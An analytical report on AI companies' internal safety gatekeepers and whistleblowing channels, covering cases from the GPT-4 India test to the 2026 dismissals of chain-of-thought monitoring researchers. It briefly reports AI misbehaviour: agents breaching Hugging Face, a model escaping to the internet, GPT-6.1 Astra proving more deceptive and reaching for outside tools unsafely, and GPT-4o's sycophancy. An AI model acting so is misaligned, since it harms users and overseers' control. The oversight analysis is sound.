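Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that also kept the decision mostly inside the company. Under Google DeepMind's February version, plans for dealing with a dangerous ability went to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council for approval. Meta relied on review by senior decision-makers. Microsoft assigned approval to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. xAI, the maker of Grok, assigned particular risks to designated "risk owners". These companies may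 have changed their arrangements since.

A council has an advantage over a single executive because its members can disagree in front of each other. Whether this helps an objector depends on who sits on the council and whether anyone outside it learns of the disagreement. An executive who both runs a product and approves its release has little reason to publicise a colleague's doubts.

Before most of these frameworks existed, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board with representatives from both companies. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. On paper, the board was stronger than OpenAI's later advisory group because it approved releases and OpenAI's chief executive could not appoint all its members.

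The board was less independent than a regulator or an outside evaluator would be, because both companies stood to gain from the releases they were judging. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and built products on its models. But it also had its own reputation to protect and could have resisted a reckless launch by OpenAI.

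## How gatekeepers at AI companies have performed

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. A gatekeeper with a formal veto can still fail if nobody asks for its decision, nobody tells it what it needs to know, or someone overrules it. Giving it more authority helps only with the last of these problems.

### When nobody asks

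The test in India took place in a new version of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, before GPT-4 was released. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, raised it in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They noted that Microsoft had first denied the test and acknowledged it only after a former OpenAI employee reported it.

The test came up again in 2026, at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, xAI, claimed that OpenAI had unlawfully abandoned its non-profit purpose. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model had posed no huge risk in India but that skipping the review set a bad precedent, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She also said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

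Campbell's worry about precedent seems right. If a company skips a review and nothing bad happens, its staff learn that the review is optional, and they may skip it again with a more dangerous model. The board's veto was also hard to enforce. Microsoft already had the model and could switch it on in its own search engine, and the board could block a release only if someone asked for approval. Microsoft did not admit what had happened until a former employee made it do so. This is a good reason to let staff escalate concerns even where a gatekeeper has a veto, because they may be the only people who notice that nobody has consulted the gatekeeper.

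A later dispute concerned whether the safety board needed to review a model at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether she believed him. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, described what appears to be the same episode. She testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had misreported the legal department's position.

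When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive. The dispute with Murati was over what the lawyers had said, so it may have been a misunderstanding, but she evidently did not think so.

Whoever is right, one executive's word about a legal opinion should not be enough to exempt a model from review. The lawyers could have sent their advice in writing to the safety board, which could then have disputed it. OpenAI's 2025 framework improves on the earlier process by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide whether a doubtful case needs review, though the group can only do so if someone tells it about the case.

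### When nobody tells

OpenAI's non-profit board ranked above the company's other gatekeepers and could dismiss the chief executive, but its directors relied on executives to tell them about upcoming releases. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

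Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to favour his side. But other directors made similar complaints. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Helen Toner, who served on the board from 2021 to 2023, accused Altman of repeated dishonesty and said the board could no longer believe what it was told. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. McCauley testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work. Toner and McCauley had both voted to remove Altman and may have wanted to justify that vote.

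In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The Indian test was one of the warning signs that led to the vote. Large numbers of staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

The board had used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and lost. Dismissal was also an indirect way to deal with missing information about releases. Directors who doubt what an executive tells them about a model can ask the people who tested it, but only if they know whom to ask and those people feel free to answer.

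A routine right to correct what executives tell the board might have worked better for Murati than a choice between silence and a leadership crisis. She and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had complained about Altman's management style before the board dismissed him. Yet she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him, and had feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Someone in her position may want the board to hear the truth about a particular model without wanting anyone to lose their job.

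### When someone overrules the reviewers

*The New York Times* reported in April 2023 that two reviewers at Google had recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's first competitor to ChatGPT, because they thought it could cause harm. According to people familiar with the process, the head of their group removed the recommendation and played down the risks before Bard launched in March.

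She disputed this, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

The manager was entitled to disagree with the two reviewers on her staff, and she may have been right about Bard. But if the anonymous accounts are accurate, the people who approved the launch read a milder assessment than the reviewers had written, and may not have known that anyone had recommended stopping it. She could easily have attached the original assessment and explained why she disagreed with it.

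A launch date can also limit what reviewers find, even when nobody rejects their advice. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered reports that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week before its launch in May 2024. The site suggested that the company was either reckless or run by managers who thought the dangers of current AI were exaggerated. An OpenAI representative replied that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal.

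Both accounts could be true. A team can have executives' support and still have only a week for testing. That may be enough for automated tests, but it is much less likely to be enough for slower work, such as having human experts attack the model. A reviewer who wants that work must then ask to postpone the launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the clearest account of a company overriding its testers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The post acknowledges that this behaviour could endanger users' mental health and explains how the update came to be released.

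For this update, OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Users tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

The update then generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results with the old one. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it informally called "vibe checks". Some of these testers said this model's behaviour felt slightly off.

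None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before launch. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop launches.

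OpenAI considered withholding the update solely because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the human testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treated the testers' warning and the lack of sycophancy tests as signs that OpenAI had released the update too soon.

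The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. A vague feeling that something is wrong is weak evidence, and testers may have had it about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about them. Their unease should have carried a lot of weight if it was rare, but it was uninformative if they felt it about nearly every update.

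OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days, giving the testers time to work out what was bothering them and write a test for it. A right to a short delay would be useful in this situation, where the objector suspects a problem but can't yet prove it. If the concern had been a false alarm, users would have waited a few more days for a somewhat more pleasant chatbot.

The damage lasted only days because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

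OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes have volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so outsiders had no chance to question it.

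These changes are improvements, but they leave the testers' standing much as it was. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, but didn't say who would give the approval. It also didn't give testers who disagreed the right to an answer or to a hearing by someone more senior. In its account, OpenAI attributes the original decision only to "we", so readers can't tell whether whoever decided had spoken to the testers or only seen a summary of their views.

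### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also stopped work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. The first public warning came from outside the company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

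The September pause, which followed another model's escape to the internet, covered training, evaluation and any other use of OpenAI's most capable models that involved outside tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This was broader than stopping a release because it also interrupted work inside the company.

It is unclear who ordered the pauses. Digital Trends attributes the September pause to OpenAI as a whole, so the decision may have come from the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or someone else. A pause that advisers impose on a reluctant chief executive is better evidence of their power than one ordered by a chief executive who was already worried. Altman had publicly supported slower AI development in September.

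Both pauses also came after models had escaped their limits. They show that OpenAI will stop expensive work when it sees a failure. But they are weak evidence that its gatekeepers can recognise a danger beforehand, since whoever approved the earlier training runs evidently thought the controls were good enough.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, having planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. During internal tests, the company's researchers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and could try to use outside tools or services when this was unsafe.

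Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* recounts that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which two. Safety staff evidently had influence, but these reports do not identify who made the final decision or show whether safety staff persuaded the chief executive, whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model.

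The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, because the problems concerned deception and reliability rather than help with weapons. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it also meant giving up the model's greater persistence, and Jain described a trade-off between safety and other goals. By this account, OpenAI withheld a more useful product because of poor safety results, which it had failed to do in April 2025.

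The comparison is limited because staff had test results showing that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse, while in 2025 they had only the testers' impressions. These cases therefore don't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch on impressions alone, as it promised.

Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Without the names and results of the two evaluations, outsiders can't judge whether the bar was sensible or how far below it the model fell, so someone who wanted the model released would have little evidence to argue from. OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so its staff were still working with a model that the public could not use.

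### Anthropic's list of its own lapses

Companies can also report failures before anyone exposes them. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old one and publicly disclosed four ways it had fallen short. Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk.

In the simplest case, Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months, and the company finished the latest ones three days late. Anthropic said the extra time had let its teams improve their elicitation, the techniques they use to draw out a model's full abilities. The new policy clarified the deadline and extended it to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

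Weak elicitation was potentially more serious. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested without them may seem less capable than it is, and a gatekeeper who relies on the result may miss a danger. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It had also disclosed the gaps in its internal report on the models' abilities, so readers of that report could have asked for better tests.

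Anthropic had also replaced its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy that specified the old ones, though it thought the new tests were stronger and the rule was ambiguous. In another area, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the safety margin the policy called for, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, because its methods could not predict the margin with confidence.

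The list is useful because outsiders can see exactly which rules Anthropic broke. They can consider a three-day delay trivial and still worry about the weak tests. Publishing the list also gives employees some reason to think the company will admit a lapse if they report one.

But Anthropic chose what to include, judged the seriousness of its own lapses and wrote the new rules, some of which were looser. A longer interval may produce better evaluations, as Anthropic argued, or it may just make a deadline easier to meet. An outside evaluator with access to the original results could have helped determine which. The list also covers only compliance with the policy, so it would not include a bad decision that followed the rules.

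### A short record from interested witnesses

Most of these cases come from OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its gatekeepers are worse than other companies'. Its former executives and directors had to testify under oath at the trial, and the company published a detailed account of the GPT-4o failure. A company that has faced no such trial and publishes little would have fewer known failures, however it behaved.

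Almost everyone who supplied the evidence had something at stake. Musk was suing a competitor, and Murati now runs an AI company. Companies have reasons to describe a stop as responsible and a lapse as minor. Witnesses under oath have a reason to be careful, but they can still misremember or disagree about what someone meant. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that Musk lost. The case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled anyone about a safety review.

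The Indian test is among the better-supported cases, because Microsoft eventually admitted it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is also strong evidence on the main point, since a company has little reason to invent a warning it ignored. The Bard case depends on anonymous sources whose account the manager disputed, and the GPT-4 Turbo case depends on people's memories of private conversations.

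Successful gatekeeping is much harder to see. The public sees an ordinary launch when a company adds a stronger safeguard at a reviewer's request, and nothing at all when a reviewer persuades executives to drop a model early enough. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was close to release and a newspaper reported the decision. The visible cases may therefore make gatekeepers look less effective than they are.

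Mistaken stops are hidden in the same way. A company that wrongly shelves a safe model rarely finds out, because nobody uses it and shows that it was harmless. By contrast, a missed danger can become apparent within a weekend, as it did with GPT-4o.

There is also no count of how many releases these gatekeepers reviewed. The worked example assumed that a gatekeeper stops 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, but readers can't tell from these cases whether either figure is realistic. Three known failures would be alarming in ten reviews but might be quite good in several hundred. Companies could reduce the uncertainty without revealing technical secrets by publishing how many releases they reviewed each year, how many they changed, delayed or stopped, and how often an executive rejected the reviewers' advice.

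## Staff who disagree: company channels and what happened to those who went further

Some of OpenAI's testers thought the GPT-4o update of April 2025 felt wrong, and OpenAI launched it anyway. Staff who disagree with a decision like that can let the matter drop, use a formal reporting channel inside the company, or go to someone outside. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their internal channels. Anthropic's channel is for reports that the company has broken its own safety policy, while OpenAI's also covers concerns about danger when nobody has broken a rule.

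### Reporting a broken rule at Anthropic

Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, updated in February 2026, lets employees raise suspicions that the company isn't following its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). They can ask an informal question or make a formal report, and can use a hotline to stay anonymous. The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates by default, but the employee can ask for a different senior leader. Anthropic updates its board on reports every quarter, but notifies it promptly only when an investigation substantiates a report and the problem involves a material safety risk.

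Anthropic first published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the company's promise to check its compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI also thought research partners and evaluation organisations could probably use the reporting channel. If so, an outside evaluator who noticed a breach would have a formal way to report it.

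The officer is the obvious person to investigate many reports. If a team finishes its evaluations three days late, as one did under the old policy, the officer can probably find out why quickly. But Anthropic's 2025 framework also made the officer one of the two people who decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. A report that this decision broke the policy therefore goes, by default, to one of the people who made it. The person reporting can ask for another senior leader to investigate, but that leader works with the officer every day and may also want the model released.

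The investigator's conclusion also affects how soon the board hears of the problem. If the officer dismisses a report, the board may first see it in a quarterly update, perhaps two months after the model came out. Under Anthropic's policy, the board usually hears about a report after someone else has ruled on it, whereas the board in the worked example ruled on every contested model itself.

The channel also covers only noncompliance. It does not cover an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release even though Anthropic ran every required evaluation and completed every document. This gap probably widened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. AIWI noted that Anthropic had other policies, not yet public, for other kinds of wrongdoing. But releasing a model that an employee considers dangerous may not count as wrongdoing under any of them.

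### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI (2026) revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January. The revised policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for "AI safety concerns". A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and risks from a model's new abilities. The procedure for safety concerns fills a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which provides only for reports of violations.

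OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, because judging them can take a lot of background knowledge. But an employee can take a concern to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

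Compliance therefore mainly reviews how people reached a decision, and much less whether they were right. That is reasonable for a team that doesn't specialise in how AI models fail. Such a review could catch a case like the Indian test of GPT-4, where nobody had asked the joint safety board for approval. It would have been less useful for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already knew about the testers' unease.

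The policy also gives a timetable for handling misconduct reports but sets no deadlines for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally provides an update within 30 days. It does not consider its review of a safety concern a formal investigation.

| Question | Anthropic's noncompliance policy | OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy |
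|---|---|---|
| What can staff report? | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Misconduct, and good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Can they stay anonymous? | Yes | Yes |
| Who examines a safety concern? | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or another senior leader on request | The Compliance team, with experts on the subject |
| When does the board hear? | Every quarter, or promptly if an investigation substantiates a material safety risk | When Compliance decides to escalate to the board's safety committee |

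Neither channel is much use to an employee who thinks the company is wrong to withhold a model. At Anthropic, they would have to show that withholding it breaks a rule. At OpenAI, they could argue that software maintainers need the model to find flaws in their code, but OpenAI's definition covers harm caused by its technology, and this harm would come from not having access to it.

Both companies prohibit retaliation. OpenAI's ban covers dismissal and subtler acts such as isolating a colleague, and protects anyone who reasonably believes there is a problem. The previous version of its policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), already protected people whose concerns turned out to be unsubstantiated. But AIWI warns that such policies generally create no enforceable legal rights unless the company explicitly grants them, and American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss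 staff at will.

OpenAI also lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first, but it defines these as government bodies, such as regulators, the police and Congress. Non-profit evaluators like METR don't count. The same policy lists disclosing information to third parties without authorisation and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee who asks an independent expert for a second opinion could therefore be breaking the policy, even if they could take the same concern to a senator.

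A channel can also fail after the right people have heard the concern. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a letter from members of Congress that cites *The New York Times*, executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter and adds that OpenAI later replayed the breach with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was done with hindsight, but it suggests that the two employees were right about the monitoring. Under the January policy, Compliance could have passed their warning to the directors, who had less reason than the executives to worry about the launch date.

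### What other developers publish

Staff at most other large developers rely on rules that outsiders cannot read. AIWI found that by December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, records that xAI had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to its employees. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer.

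A later survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), asked whether companies protect people who report in good faith, even if they are not certain. Four companies answered yes. The survey also listed credible safety concerns where no specific rule has been broken as a category that a policy might cover. A good question for every developer is whether its policy covers such concerns, though a survey answer is much weaker evidence than a policy employees can quote.

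A published policy may still work badly. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many whistleblowers stay anonymous and how often someone suffers retaliation. Without such figures, an unused hotline could mean that the company has few problems or that staff don't trust the hotline.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Before 2024, OpenAI's agreements with its staff discouraged them from criticising the company even after they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign one when he left. Quartz reported that he forfeited his equity in the company as a result.

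In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, often called "A Right to Warn". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments.

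- To stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to take away vested benefits as punishment for it.
- To create a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

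The signatories limited their fourth and boldest request, the right to go public. They accepted that people should avoid disclosing secrets unnecessarily and that, once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first. A company could therefore make going public less necessary by building a channel that worked.

Companies granted the first request most fully. AIWI says that OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from new contracts and released most former employees from old ones, and that Anthropic removed such terms from its standard agreements. According to CapEdge, Altman also said OpenAI had removed provisions that let it cancel vested equity. These changes were improvements, because an employee with most of their savings in company shares could hardly have ignored a threat to take them away.

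OpenAI met the second request only in part. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, but their reports go to Compliance, which decides whether the board should hear the concern. OpenAI does not promise a route to an independent organisation. It also did not accept the fourth request. According to its own summary of the January 2026 policy (OpenAI, 2026), it still forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and cites national security as a reason.

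In 2024, some OpenAI staff also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They said OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Among other things, they objected to non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reporting securities violations to the agency, according to a letter published by Law360. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

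Publicity seems to have achieved more here than internal complaint. OpenAI changed its agreements after the dispute became public, and the people best placed to object had already left. Two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, signed the letter as former OpenAI employees and later joined Anthropic. That is mildly encouraging for anyone thinking of speaking out, but neither had to go back to the managers they had criticised.

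### A security memo and an image generator

By his own account, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, shared it with some board members after a security incident, and received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

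OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising security concerns. Both sides agree that he shared a document, though they may disagree about whether it was confidential and whether dismissal was a fair response. The warning is more troubling, if he described it accurately, because directors are supposed to oversee the company and an employee who tells them about weak security is hardly leaking. Employees who heard about the warning would have had good reason not to send the board a similar memo.

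Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, worried that Copilot Designer, an image generator built on an OpenAI model, produced violent and sexual pictures. He first tried to persuade Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. In March 2024, he wrote to the company's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. After the press covered his letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

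Jones had a big advantage over Aschenbrenner because Copilot Designer was already public. He could send the agency examples that anyone could check, without revealing how the model worked. An objection could do the most good before a model is released, but objecting this way is much harder then because almost everything that would convince an outsider is confidential.

### The dismissals of October 2026

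In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on monitoring "chain of thought", the notes in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. Researchers can read these notes to detect when a model is planning something its users did not ask for. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged companies to preserve the ability to monitor these notes.

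The researchers feared that new model designs would let AI systems do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *The Wall Street Journal* published the fullest account of what followed, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also shared a version with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

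Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

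The researchers say they were given somewhat different explanations. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that he was "told verbally" he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni recalled being told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI had blamed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately.

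All three denied leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denied being The Information's source. Balesni said on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. The letter addressed nearly every gatekeeper the company has, but they published it only after losing their jobs. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said their outside contacts were coordinated with board members and top executives.

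They made modest recommendations. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company, make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi). Their recommendations did not include getting their jobs back.

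OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement, published by Financial Express, the company said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter's recommendations and promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

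### What the public evidence can settle

The two sides agree that the three researchers had openly argued for stronger safety measures. They also agree that at least two had worked with outside researchers, and that OpenAI knew about at least some of that contact. Neither side disputes that some of the three had used disappearing messages on an app OpenAI had not approved for work, or that Wang had opened an executive's email. These facts don't show whether the researchers passed on anything confidential.

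Outsiders can't determine that from the evidence so far. OpenAI has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing the details, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes. Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI may be unable to prove that they contained company secrets, and the researchers have lost their best evidence if the messages were harmless. OpenAI's position on Wang is particularly hard to follow, because a spokeswoman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had no problem with her access to the inbox. It may have objected to how she used it, but it has not explained this publicly.

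OpenAI's explanation would be easier to judge if we knew how the company treats employees who break the same rules without criticising it. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them for work and kept their jobs, the explanation would be much less convincing, though dismissals of others for similar conduct would support it.

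Some evidence supports OpenAI. Korbak had publicly said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests OpenAI tolerated a good deal of criticism. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development, but so had more than a thousand other people at leading AI companies, so her signature alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal.

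As in Aschenbrenner's case, OpenAI dismissed critics of its safety or security after they had shared something with outside researchers. This similarity is limited evidence of OpenAI's motive. People who worry about safety are more likely both to complain and to consult outsiders, so even a company that punished only real leaks would sometimes dismiss its critics. A company looking for a pretext to dismiss critics would also find one most easily among those who talk to outsiders.

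Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped the dismissals had resulted from a badly run investigation, affected by paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. This seems at least as plausible as a deliberate purge, because OpenAI was looking for a leak, had recently suffered several security failures, and was working out new procedures for outside investigators as it went along. If investigators made honest mistakes, an appeal to someone who had not taken part in the investigation could have caught them before OpenAI dismissed anyone.

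Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November the company signed the agreements with METR and three other evaluators. It is too early to know whether those evaluators will hear less from staff. Wang said she was worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on, which no contract with an evaluator can prevent.

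On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. Detailed answers could settle much of the dispute, though OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to give politicians its former employees' personnel records.

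### Confidentiality and the need for outside advice

OpenAI has good reasons to keep its designs secret, and some of them concern safety. Competitors would pay a great deal to know how Astra works, and hostile governments would like to know too. The leak could also spread the technique that worried the researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused", but feared that it could set off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A safety researcher who wanted to prevent that race might have agreed with him that the design should stay secret.

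Staff also have good reasons to consult people outside the company. Their colleagues have read the same test results and may miss the same problems. Most of those colleagues also own shares that could lose value if a launch is delayed. An independent expert can tell an employee that a worry is groundless, preventing a needless escalation. Evaluators also depend on staff to tell them which records matter. METR could not have learned much from thousands of agents' messages if nobody at OpenAI had been willing to explain them.

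The conflict is hardest to resolve when the design itself is the danger. Anthropic told its staff in October that they should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, with exceptions that include model architectures, which it thought were especially likely to leak. The rule is generous in most respects. But under it, an Anthropic employee who had Balesni's worry, that a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning, could not describe the architecture to the evaluators, only its effects on monitoring.

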